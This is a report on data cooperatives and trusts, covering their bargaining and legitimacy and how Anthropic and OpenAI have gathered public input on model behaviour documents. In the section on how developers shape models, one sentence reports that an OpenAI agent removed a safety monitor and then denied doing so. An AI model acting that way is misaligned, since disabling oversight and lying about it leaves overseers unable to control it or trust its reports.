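Trustees who make a poor decision honestly are harder to correct than a cooperative's board. Courts generally ask whether trustees acted loyally, with care and within their powers, and seldom replace a trustee's reasonable judgement with their own. Members of a cooperative can vote out a board because they dislike what it did, though few may vote. A trust could narrow the difference by letting beneficiaries replace the trustees at fixed intervals, or by requiring a beneficiary vote on any irreversible licence.

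### People who are neither members nor beneficiaries

Members can unanimously approve a deal that does more harm than good if the people it harms have no vote. In the earlier hospital example, 200 of 1,000 patients share their records, and a developer learns something it can apply to the other 800. Suppose each of the 200 receives €50, and each of the others loses €20 because an insurer uses the finding to raise premiums. The members gain €10,000 in total, and the others lose €16,000.

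A loyal trustee might accept the same deal, because her duty is to the 200 beneficiaries. If she refused €10,000 to protect strangers, a beneficiary might reasonably complain. The trust's terms could name the other patients as beneficiaries too, or forbid the sale of findings to insurers. Adding the other patients would give her two groups with opposing interests, and she would need to know roughly who those patients were and what they stood to lose. A ban on certain uses is simpler and easier for outsiders to check.

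A cooperative could reserve board seats for non-members or give an outside ethics committee a veto. Members would lose some income and control, so the cooperative might recruit fewer people. These measures would also protect non-members only partly. If the developer can learn the same pattern from 200 patients at another hospital, the first group loses €10,000 by refusing and the outsiders are no better off. Only a rule that binds the insurer would protect the 800 outsiders regardless of where the data came from.

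### Splitting licences, members and votes

A cooperative can avoid some of these conflicts by making fewer decisions on behalf of all its members. For example, it can license data separately for each purpose, so that a member can allow medical research and refuse advertising. This works better for a medical study than for training a general-purpose model, because a developer can't easily limit what the model has learned to one use.

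Splitting permissions by purpose also reduces what the cooperative can offer a buyer who needs all of them. Suppose 60 percent of members agree to each of three purposes, and their choices about each are independent. A developer that needs all three permissions would then get data from only about 22 percent of members (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

Sub-groups let members with similar interests decide for themselves. Iliopoulos and Cook describe farm cooperatives that keep a separate pool of members' capital for each line of business, so a grain farmer doesn't have to finance a fruit cannery. In a data cooperative, each sub-group could approve its own uses and keep its own fees, so the translators who would lose from a licence could stay out of the group that negotiates it.

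Each sub-group needs its own meetings, records and perhaps lawyers. A more serious problem is that sub-groups with similar data may compete with each other. In the earlier example, where a developer could use either of two pools, members received $5 each when the pools negotiated separately and $14 when they negotiated together. A cooperative could let sub-groups decide who may use their data but have one negotiator set the price for all of them.

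According to Hansmann, many farm marketing cooperatives give members votes, as well as earnings, in proportion to the value of what they deliver. Suppose the two translators who gain from the licence contribute four texts each and the other three contribute one each. With one vote per text, the licence passes by eight votes to three, and the group gains the 14 it would have lost. But the same two could also pass a licence that brought them 1 each and cost the others 10 each. How much people contribute is a poor guide to how much a decision will hurt them. For example, a patient with one embarrassing record may have more at stake than another with 50 ordinary ones.

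Individual opt-outs protect people more directly. The two patients with a stigmatised illness could withhold their records, and the other three could still sell theirs. But opting out helps only when the harm comes from the use of a person's own data. The three translators would lose work to the model whether or not it was trained on their texts.

How much opt-outs weaken the cooperative's bargaining position depends on who leaves and what they do next. In an earlier example, 2,000 specialists held data worth $40 million to a developer, whose best alternative was worth $5 million. Supplying the data cost $1 million, and the two sides split the surplus equally. The table shows hypothetical outcomes if 200 specialists opt out, with developer values and prices in millions of dollars.

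| What the 200 do | Developer's value with the cooperative's data | Developer's value without it | Price | Each remaining member receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opts out | 40 | 5 | 18 | $8,500 |
| Withhold ordinary records | 38 | 5 | 17 | About $8,900 |
| Withhold the rarest records | 25 | 5 | 10.5 | About $5,300 |
| Sell their records separately | 40 | 25 | 8 | About $3,900 |

When the 200 withhold ordinary records, the price falls slightly, but each remaining member receives a little more because fewer people share it. Withholding the rarest records does much more damage, and people with unusual conditions may well be the most likely to opt out. The worst case is when the 200 sell separately, because the developer then has most of what it needs and the other 1,800 have little to bargain with.

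A cooperative could therefore let members refuse any use of their records but forbid them, for a fixed period, to license the same records to another buyer. Sapiro's contracts with the tobacco growers worked in a similar way, and the pools found them expensive to enforce. A data cooperative would have one cheaper penalty, because it could withhold the share of fees due to any member who sold elsewhere. That would deter few people if a developer offered them more than their share.

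## How have AI developers used public input on model behaviour?

People who supply training data may care about how the model behaves as well as what they are paid. AI developers mostly decide how models behave themselves, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public for their views.

### How a developer shapes a model's behaviour

A developer usually starts by writing a document describing how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. *Claude's Constitution* says that Anthropic tries to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it.

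The developer then trains the model to follow the document. In a method called Constitutional AI, the model writes two answers to the same request, and an AI model picks the one that better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen one. The written principles replace some of the human raters who would otherwise pick the better answer. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic also uses its constitution to produce synthetic training data.

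Finally, the developer tests the model, which may not follow the document. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Outsiders can propose or vote on the document's text, judge answers during training, or help write the tests. Users can also give a model instructions, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that they can do so only within boundaries OpenAI sets. Those instructions don't change how the model treats anyone else.

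### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write a set of principles, then trained a model on them. The project's team included Divya Siddarth, who had argued that rights over shared data should be collective. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step.

They recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company they used could not balance the sample by race. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot runs without that filter had produced poor data.

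Participants used Polis, a website where people mark each other's statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Each had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

The researchers removed some statements based on what the model could do at the time. For example, they dropped the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report anything. A model that can send email could report it, so the public's view on whether it should would now be useful.

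The researchers had also supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They doubt that these affected the result much, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But the examples showed those voters what a suitable statement looked like, which may have shaped what they wrote.

To choose among the 275, software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement received a score:

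score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose, with invented figures, that group A is twice the size of group B. If 95 percent of A and 40 percent of B support a statement, 77 percent of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.38. A statement that 90 percent of A and 85 percent of B support scores 0.77. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed roughly 85 percent support in both groups.

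*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the larger group could not outvote the smaller one. Minorities that did not form their own group had much less protection. If blind people made up 5 percent of each group and all opposed a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.90.

The researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, because a document of similar size was more likely to work with the existing training method. They merged similar statements so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight, and reworded the results as instructions beginning "Choose the response that".

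Participants mostly agreed. Huang, Liao and colleagues measured division on a scale from 0, when everyone votes the same way, to 1, when votes split evenly. The median statement scored 0.25, about what it would score if 80 percent agreed and 5 percent disagreed. But some statements were ones few people would object to, such as that AI should be respectful. The method also discarded statements that divided the groups, so the public constitution gave no guidance on the questions they disagreed about. Nor did it state which principle should take priority when two conflicted.

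### What the public's principles changed

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than bad.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution, which makes differences in their results easier to attribute. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3 percent for the public model and 72.4 percent for the other) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on access.

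Human raters found the two models about equally helpful but judged the standard model slightly more harmless. Its 22-point lead, on a scale like the one used to rank chess players, means raters would favour it in about 53 percent of comparisons. The difference was only just statistically significant.

When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. However, the public model declined to answer political questions more often than the standard model did, probably because its principles favoured impartiality. As a result, its stated opinions matched those of every American political group less well, by two to three percentage points. A model can therefore follow people's wishes and still match their opinions less closely, which a test of how well opinions match would count as a failure.

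Huang, Liao and colleagues did not directly measure how faithfully either model followed its principles. They published the anonymised votes and the code that turned them into a constitution, so anyone can check what a different cut-off would have produced.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

According to OODA Loop, OpenAI ran a programme of grants for outside experiments, then set up a Collective Alignment team to gather public views on its models' behaviour. In August 2025 the company published the team's comparison of the Model Spec with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries (*Collective alignment*, 2025).

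Participants, who did not read the Spec, saw between five and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. For each request they ranked four answers, explained their choice and rated possible criteria for a good answer. OpenAI's models had written the answers to represent a range of views.

OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec and found that participants agreed with that ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Participants disagreed with the Spec mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

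The 80 percent figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had learned from data on human preferences. That training may have shifted its rankings towards what people like, making the Spec look more popular than it is.

The sample was also too small to represent most of the countries in it. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, leaving an average of about 37 from each of the other 18 countries. Even if OpenAI had picked those 37 at random, a result for one country could easily be wrong by 16 percentage points. Participants also had to be able to read English.

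OpenAI tried two methods of turning rankings into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought rankings based on the Spec closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed things the model missed, for example that participants would want an answer to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The researcher could not, however, have handled a much larger survey. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant.

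Staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, practical limits and product changes already under way. OpenAI distinguishes clarifications, where participants want what the Spec already intends, from changes of principle. It says it is less likely to accept changes to its higher-ranking rules.

One clarification OpenAI accepted was about political writing. The Spec already allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new wording allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" whatever the topic, politician or party (OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025)). LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports that OpenAI did not adopt two more substantial requests. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass targeting. Many also supported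 erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more work on safeguards.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument on political content. A participant who ranks one persuasive message judges only that message, whereas the company has to consider what happens if someone sends a million. The participants never had a chance to respond to this argument. A second round would have shown whether it changed their minds or whether they thought OpenAI had exaggerated the risk.

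### Criteria written by the crowd

The same participants also supplied material for testing models. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that the participants had rated or written for each request in *CoVal*. After cleaning, the collection covered 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria, and about 17 people on average had considered each request.

Participants rated each criterion from −10, for something an answer should avoid, to 10, for something it should do. An answer earns points for every criterion it meets:

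points = average rating × fourth root of the number of raters

OpenAI then divides the total by the highest score an answer could get. Ratings capture how strongly people feel, which a simple vote does not. But the formula gives little weight to how many people rated a criterion. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it is worth 10 points, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. Participants could also add their own criteria, which nobody else rated, so a criterion that one person writes and gives a 10 is also worth 10 points. As with the translators deciding on a licence, people who know this have a reason to exaggerate.

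Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the requests, using new answers and 982 raters, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When two answers had different scores, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The scores matched the order of the crowd's average ranking for about 75 percent of pairs, so they are more useful for describing a group's overall preferences than an individual's.

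A shorter version of the collection keeps at most four criteria per request, all highly rated and compatible with each other. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to keep to economics and leave out moral or religious comment, while others wanted it to discuss Islam or harm to women. The short list includes a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality, which goes against what the first group wanted, and it doesn't record their objection. Most people in rural Senegal could not have joined the study because it required participants to read English.

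### Who writes the current documents?

Anthropic published its current constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. It lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models as authors and acknowledges outside reviewers. Willison (2026) counted 15 reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy.

The new constitution would be harder to put to a vote than the 2023 principles were. It is more than 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) emphasises how thoroughly the document explains the reasons for the company's intentions. Participants could vote on a one-line principle in seconds, but few could judge a long chain of reasoning without several days and some help.

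Anthropic has instead held conversations with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026). It hopes that these conversations "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviour it tests. One session discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to be reminded of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests, although the company does not yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from the pause.

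A conversation like this can produce an idea that a survey would not, because the participants know something the developer doesn't. But the developer chooses whom to invite and which ideas to try. One participant told Scientific American that everyone at his meeting was keen to listen, but that there was "a question of what do we do with this information". Anthropic has held more than a dozen such meetings, according to the Cosmos Institute.

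In its largest public input exercise, Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many hoped for more time outside work (Anthropic, *2026 Public Benefit Report*). These responses are useful for designing products but give little guidance on how a model should answer a question about abortion or an election.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin reports that the company has invited the public to say where they disagree with the balance between them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that few people would object to any of the five, but that they often conflict, so the document is about trade-offs. He also thinks that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little help with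 hard cases. His criticism also applies to public consultation, because asking people whether they favour honesty or care will produce agreement and leave the difficult choices to the company.

The update also removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which OpenAI treated as style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. Members of the public might have agreed with him, but OpenAI had no obligation to ask them first.

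The 2025 survey used requests based on that February's Spec, so its 80 percent agreement may not hold for the new version. Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, which makes a large change in agreement unlikely, but OpenAI would need to repeat the survey to know.

### How the methods compare

| | Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | OpenAI's survey (2025) | CoVal follow-up (2026) | Anthropic's dialogues (2026) |
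|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,002 US adults, balanced on four traits | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | 685 earlier participants and 297 new ones | Invited members of more than 15 traditions |
| Who framed the questions | Participants, after 21 examples from researchers | OpenAI | OpenAI, using participants' criteria | Anthropic and its guests |
| Where input entered | The principles used in training | Proposed changes to the Spec | Scores for testing answers | Ideas for the constitution, training and tests |
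| Repeated? | No repeat reported | Follow-up on criteria only | No repeat reported | Yes, with different groups |
| Was the developer bound by the result? | No | No | No | No |

Participants seem to have had more freedom to raise their own concerns when less depended on their input. Those in the 2023 exercise had the most freedom, and researchers trained a model directly on their principles, but that model was an experiment, which they compared with one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. OpenAI's participants could only react to answers the company had prepared, but the company used some of their views to revise the document that guides its products.

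OpenAI responded to public input more fully than the other developers did. It published the participants' data and explained which requests it had turned down and why, so outsiders can dispute its reasons. It was not obliged to do this, and it could skip the next survey or ignore the results.

No outside body is known to have a vote on Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Soon after Anthropic released its constitution, Lawfare treated who else might help shape it as an open question. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI describes public feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control", but that control would be stronger if the feedback could block a change.

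OpenAI and the 2023 researchers recruited people as individuals, and Anthropic chose its guests for their knowledge of a tradition. No cooperative, union or data trust appears among the participants in any of these exercises. Survey participants also had no organisation to follow up for them. When OpenAI turned down the request for tailored political content, for example, the people who supported it had no representative to ask for the evidence or press for another round.

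## Could a data cooperative or trust legitimately speak for people on how models behave?

A cooperative or trust that licenses data to OpenAI or Anthropic might also ask for a say in the documents that set out how the company's models should behave. Its members chose to join, but the models also affect people who never joined and may never have heard of it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) describes the central question of legitimacy as why some people may hold power over others when everyone is free and equal.

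### What makes a representative legitimate?

Discussions of political representation usually start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. Pitkin distinguished authorisation, which is how representatives get their position, from accountability, which is how people can punish or remove them. An election provides both, but neither shows whether a representative does the work well. Pitkin thought representing people mainly means acting in their interest and responding to their wishes.

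Some representatives act as delegates and do what their constituents ask, while others act as trustees and follow their own judgement. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a member of parliament who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them. A cooperative that puts each question to a vote works like a delegate, and a data trust works more like Burke's MP. Pitkin accepted that a representative may depart from people's wishes as long as she doesn't remain in serious conflict with them. On that view, a trustee could answer a developer's question about something her beneficiaries have never considered. She would have to tell them what she said so that they could object.

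Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, objects that Pitkin takes the group for granted. Anyone who speaks for a group also describes it, and the group may reject the description. In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed voters as deeply worried about immigration, but the result did not support that portrayal. A patients' cooperative that told a developer "patients want blunt answers" would be making a similar claim. Saward warns that such claims can silence the people they describe, because the claimant speaks in their place. In *Making Representations*, he adds that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. For a data cooperative, it is unclear whether that constituency is its members or everyone who encounters the model.

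In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) gives two reasons why people could be obliged to obey a collective decision they disagree with: it came from the people's own preferences, or it serves their common interest. Schmidt (2010) adds the quality of the procedure that leads from preferences to results. A body that wants to speak about model behaviour must therefore show that someone authorised it, that someone can call it to account, that it includes the people its proposals would affect, that its procedure is fair and that its results are good. How much it must show depends on what it does.

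### Advising as one voice among many

Advice needs the least justification because a developer can ignore it, and Scharpf's demand concerns decisions that bind people. The body still needs its members' permission to advise. Someone who joined a cooperative to sell translations has not asked it to comment on how models discuss abortion, so members should vote on whether it may advise and on which subjects.

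Membership figures can exaggerate how many people support a recommendation. Suppose 5 percent of a cooperative's 500,000 members vote on a recommendation, and 60 percent of those voters approve it. The cooperative can truthfully say that 15,000 people, or 3 percent of its members, support the recommendation. If it claimed to speak for all 500,000, it would be including 475,000 people who didn't vote and 10,000 who voted against it.

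A developer can also make an organization a group's representative even though nobody chose it. The philosopher Wendy Salkin calls this audience conferral, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An audience can do this by, for example, inviting someone to stand in for a group or treating that person's statements as the group's own. The person may not know about the role or want it. In 2022 a developer could have treated Driver's Seat as speaking for gig drivers, although hardly any of its app users had a vote.

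Advice from organisations such as cooperatives leaves out people who belong to none. This matters little if the developer also listens to other groups and individuals, but a great deal if it uses one cooperative's advice as a reason not to ask anyone else. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* treats public challenge as a backstop against the exclusion of marginalised interests. A cooperative can help by publishing its advice with the vote count and dissenting members' arguments, so that outsiders can challenge it.

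### Supplying members' judgements as training data

A developer could instead pay members to compare a model's answers and use their judgements in training. Members would then influence the model without staff deciding which recommendations to accept, but their influence would depend on how many judges the cooperative supplied.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer collects judgements on a question from 1,000 people, 300 of them members of one cooperative. Answer A is preferred by 80 percent of the members but only 40 percent of the other 700 people, which makes 52 percent overall. If the developer trains the model to give the more popular answer, those 300 people have changed the answer for every user. The developer could correct for this by giving the members' judgements less weight. If people like them make up 3 percent of the population, counting them as 3 percent of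 the total brings support for A down to about 41 percent. To do that, the developer has to know which judgements came from the cooperative and how its members differ from other people.

Weighting makes the judges resemble the public, which Pitkin calls descriptive representation, but it does not authorise them to speak for the public. A judge who is paid by the hour to compare answers has sold her work and may not know what the developer will do with it. Nobody can remove her for judging badly, and she can choose only between the answers she sees. Users who speak languages that the judges don't speak have no influence.

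Representation matters little when a question calls for expertise. Radiologists don't need to be elected to mark a model's reading of a scan as wrong, because they are supplying knowledge. But patients have at least as good a claim as radiologists to a say in how bluntly a model should deliver a diagnosis.

### A binding say

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) sets out levels for how much power an organisation, such as an AI developer, has handed to a public process. The idea comes partly from the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. The table applies these levels to a hypothetical rule on political persuasion.

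| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The developer writes the rule |
| 1 | Informs the developer, which chooses the question and interprets the answer | A survey shows that people dislike tailored political messages |
| 2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it by a method fixed beforehand | A panel writes the rule; the developer may reject it only on listed grounds |
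| 3 | Produces a binding decision, if it is feasible | The panel's rule takes effect |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition occurs | Each new model triggers a panel |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | Public bodies can change the trigger |

Ovadya and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2023 public constitution as a move from level 0 to level 1. They note that Anthropic trained a released model on one of its clauses, so the exercise had a small effect outside the laboratory. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's principles. OpenAI's 2025 survey also fits level 1, because the company chose the questions and interpreted the answers.

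A high level does not mean that the people deciding represent anyone. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues warn that handing power to a poor process can commit an organisation to a poor decision.

A data cooperative with a binding vote on a general model would make decisions for people outside its membership. Scharpf argues that the people who govern should match the people they govern. When Germany's central bank set interest rates, its choices could cause unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised them. In the example cooperative of 500,000 members, 12,501 voters could form a majority at 5 percent turnout. If the developer had 100 million users, those voters would be deciding for all of them.

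Scharpf argues that majority rule also depends on the minority trusting the majority to consider its welfare. He thinks this trust requires a shared identity. Members of a data cooperative may lack one, and outsiders have no reason to assume they share one with the members. He notes that professional associations and unions govern their own members, but mostly through voluntary compliance or with legal backing. A cooperative has no comparable claim on people who never joined.

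A cooperative's claim to speak for people is stronger when a rule mainly affects its members. Suppose most speakers of a small language belong to a cooperative that licenses recordings of their traditional stories. If it demands that a model not invent new sacred stories in that language, the people making the rule are nearly the same as the people it affects. Speakers outside the cooperative would still need a way to object, particularly younger ones who may want something different from the elders.

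A cooperative could use its contract to secure a fair process for making rules that affect everyone, instead of a seat for itself. For example, it could license its data only if the developer promised to put certain changes to an independent public panel and publish reasons for any refusal. The cooperative could sue if the developer broke this promise, which members of the public usually could not do. Ovadya and colleagues list this kind of outside enforcement among the conditions for sharing power.

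However, members would pay for the promise through a lower price for their data. In the earlier example of 2,000 specialists whose data sells for $18 million, suppose keeping the promise would cost the developer $2 million. If the two sides still split the gains evenly, the price falls to $17 million, and each specialist gives up $500 for something that benefits every user. Few may agree to that. A group whose data the developer can easily replace could not get the promise.

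### Selling to a developer while advising it

A body that both sells data to a developer and advises on its models depends on that developer for money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane identified seven ways of holding international organisations to account, one of which is a funder's power to withhold money. The developer would have that power, so the body would answer partly to the company it was advising.

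Suppose a patients' cooperative earns $2 million a year, $1.6 million of it from one developer, and thinks that developer's model gives unsafe advice on drug doses. Even if the developer makes no threats, staff whose salaries depend on the licence being renewed may put off raising the problem until next year.

Unions have a similar relationship with employers but are usually funded by their members' dues, so an employer can't cut a union's budget to punish it for complaining. Pension trustees may be appointed by an employer or a union, but the law requires them to act for the beneficiaries either way, as the judge insisted in the mineworkers' case. Patient groups that take money from drug companies are the closest parallel. They may comment on drugs their funders sell, and their members often sincerely want those drugs, so outsiders can't tell whether the money affected the advice.

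A data cooperative that depended on licence fees would be in the same position as the patient groups. A data trust would add the trustees' legal duty, but its income would still come from developers. Dues would make either more independent. If 500,000 members each paid $1 a year, a separate advisory office would have $500,000 a year and would not need developers' money. But members might earn only about $5 a year from their data, so the dues would take a fifth of that. A cheaper precaution is to publish every payment and finish negotiating the licence before giving any advice, though everyone would still be thinking about the next renewal.

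The members' own interests create a different conflict. A translators' cooperative might advise that a model should never translate a contract without telling the user to have a professional check it. That may be good advice, but it would also bring members work. People expect a union to speak for its members rather than for customers, and they discount what it says accordingly. People should treat a data cooperative the same way, so a translators' cooperative will be more credible if it says what translators want than if it claims to know what the public wants.

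### A standing body or a one-off panel?

Supporters of data cooperatives can reply that consultations run by the developer are no more independent. They can add that a paid, permanent body can at least follow up, for example by employing someone to read each new version of the Model Spec and ask what happened to last year's proposals.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes accountability through punishment from accountability through giving reasons and answering questions. A standing body can offer its members both. Mansbridge also argues that people have less need to punish representatives if they choose ones who already share their aims. The many competing trusts that Delacroix and Lawrence proposed would let people choose this way.

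The right to leave is a weaker part of the defence. A member who likes her payments but objects to the advice has to give them up to protest. Many members will never hear about the advice, and non-members have nothing to withdraw.

A standing body can follow up better than a developer's panel, but it is worse than a well-recruited panel at including people who would never join. A cooperative could combine these strengths by paying an outside organiser to draw 200 people by lot from the general public, including non-members, and then pressing the developer to act on their recommendations. At the rates used earlier for a panel of members, that would cost about $48,000.

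### Random samples, elected governments and expert boards

Ovadya and colleagues mostly have in mind panels of people chosen by lot to represent the population, who hear evidence and discuss it before deciding. These panels include people without the time or interest to join a cooperative. But nobody authorised the members, nobody can vote them out, and a small minority may be nearly absent. A group that is 1 percent of the population would have two seats on average in a panel of 200, and sometimes none.

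In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI developers and national governments. They address how fast developers should build more powerful models, not how the models should behave. They argue that evaluators cannot reassure a developer's rivals if the developer hires them and defines the risk limits they use. A cooperative that depends on a developer's fees would have the same trouble reassuring the public.

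Elected governments have the clearest authorisation, since voters can remove them and their laws bind everyone in the country. But an American law on model behaviour would also affect users in Kenya, much as German interest rates affected French workers. A government that controls models' answers about politics would also be tempted to favour itself. Ovadya and colleagues add that governments often move more slowly than companies.

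Governments also have to use their power. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that the heads of the largest AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and argues that any system should be representative, transparent and accountable. If people mainly want their government to act, a data cooperative is a poor substitute for that.

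Expert boards know more than most panels, and Scharpf's second ground of legitimacy, good results, gives some support to unelected bodies. He counts independent courts among the institutions that protect minorities from majorities. An expert board could likewise check whether a popular rule would harm a small group, or whether a model follows the published rules. But Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024) objects in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that closed circles of experts and interest groups already settle most questions about controlling AI, although those questions are political. A data cooperative is itself an interest group, so the objection applies to it too.

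### Should the public share these decisions at all?

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that these decisions do not need wider participation to be legitimate, and that such participation would duplicate existing institutions and take so many resources that it creates injustices. He also thinks it would produce its own moral oversights and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

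The objection about resources applies most strongly to cooperatives. People with spare time and money can more easily attend meetings and study proposals, so a body open to everyone may give more influence to those who already have it. A randomly selected panel that pays its members largely avoids this problem. The objection about duplication is weaker while the White House leaves audits to company boards, but it would become stronger if Congress created a regulator.

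The question of legitimacy arises only if a private company's model exercises power over people. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* observes that privately run automated systems already influence people's finances, careers and access to healthcare. A chatbot's default treatment of an election, repeated to millions of people, might be power in this sense, though its tone hardly seems to be.

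*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) is sceptical for another reason. It argues that the public cannot realistically control large models because building them takes so much technical effort, organisation and energy. But a developer can keep the computers and still accept an outside decision on one rule. The levels in Ovadya and colleagues' scale apply to one kind of decision at a time, so a company could be at level 4 for its behaviour document and at level 2 for releasing models. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, go further, identifying eight common sceptical arguments they consider misconceptions.

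Ovadya and colleagues think only some decisions should be collective. They see a stronger moral case for sharing power when a decision harms or benefits third parties, when the people affected cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify a collective process. By those tests, a user can decide alone how formal a model should be, but not whether it writes persuasive messages to her neighbours. A cooperative's members have no special claim to settle that second question either.

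Sharing power could also slow a company down or reduce its profits. Ovadya and colleagues answer that developers may need public trust, and that a process they adopt voluntarily could cost less than forced regulation. That is a reasonable argument for consultation, but it gives a developer little reason to accept a decision it strongly dislikes. To ensure that it accepted such a decision, the developer would have to bind itself before it knew what the public would decide.

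### The Inference Cooperative

A cooperative can also avoid speaking for outsiders by deciding only for its members. The Inference Cooperative, which began in September 2026, lets its members choose which AI models they use. Its founder explains in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* (Schneider, 2026) that inference, which means running a finished model to answer a request, suits a cooperative because its cost rises with use and it needs no large investment at the start. That removes much of the difficulty that Dow thinks keeps worker-run firms rare.

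At first, Schneider held all the power, under a charter that required this to change once the cooperative had 50 members, which took about a month. Members then agreed to a new charter that lets them adopt binding policies and dismiss him as general manager, though they have done neither. Legally, the cooperative operates under the sponsorship of Metagov, a non-profit research network that Schneider co-leads, so the members' powers may depend partly on Metagov respecting the charter.

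The Inference Cooperative says its dues start at $5 a month and each member gets a vote and $15 of monthly credit, whatever they pay. Members can leave at any time, and they can choose models that run in an encrypted form even the cooperative cannot read, models that run on renewable power, or models that public bodies have developed. The cooperative expects its prices to change as use grows, which seems likely if many members pay $5 and spend the whole credit.

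The cooperative has little trouble with legitimacy because its members authorised it, can dismiss its manager and bear most of the consequences of its decisions. Scharpf cites a maxim of Roman law that people who consent to something cannot complain of harm from it. This covers most of what the cooperative does, but it covers less if a member uses a model to deceive other people.

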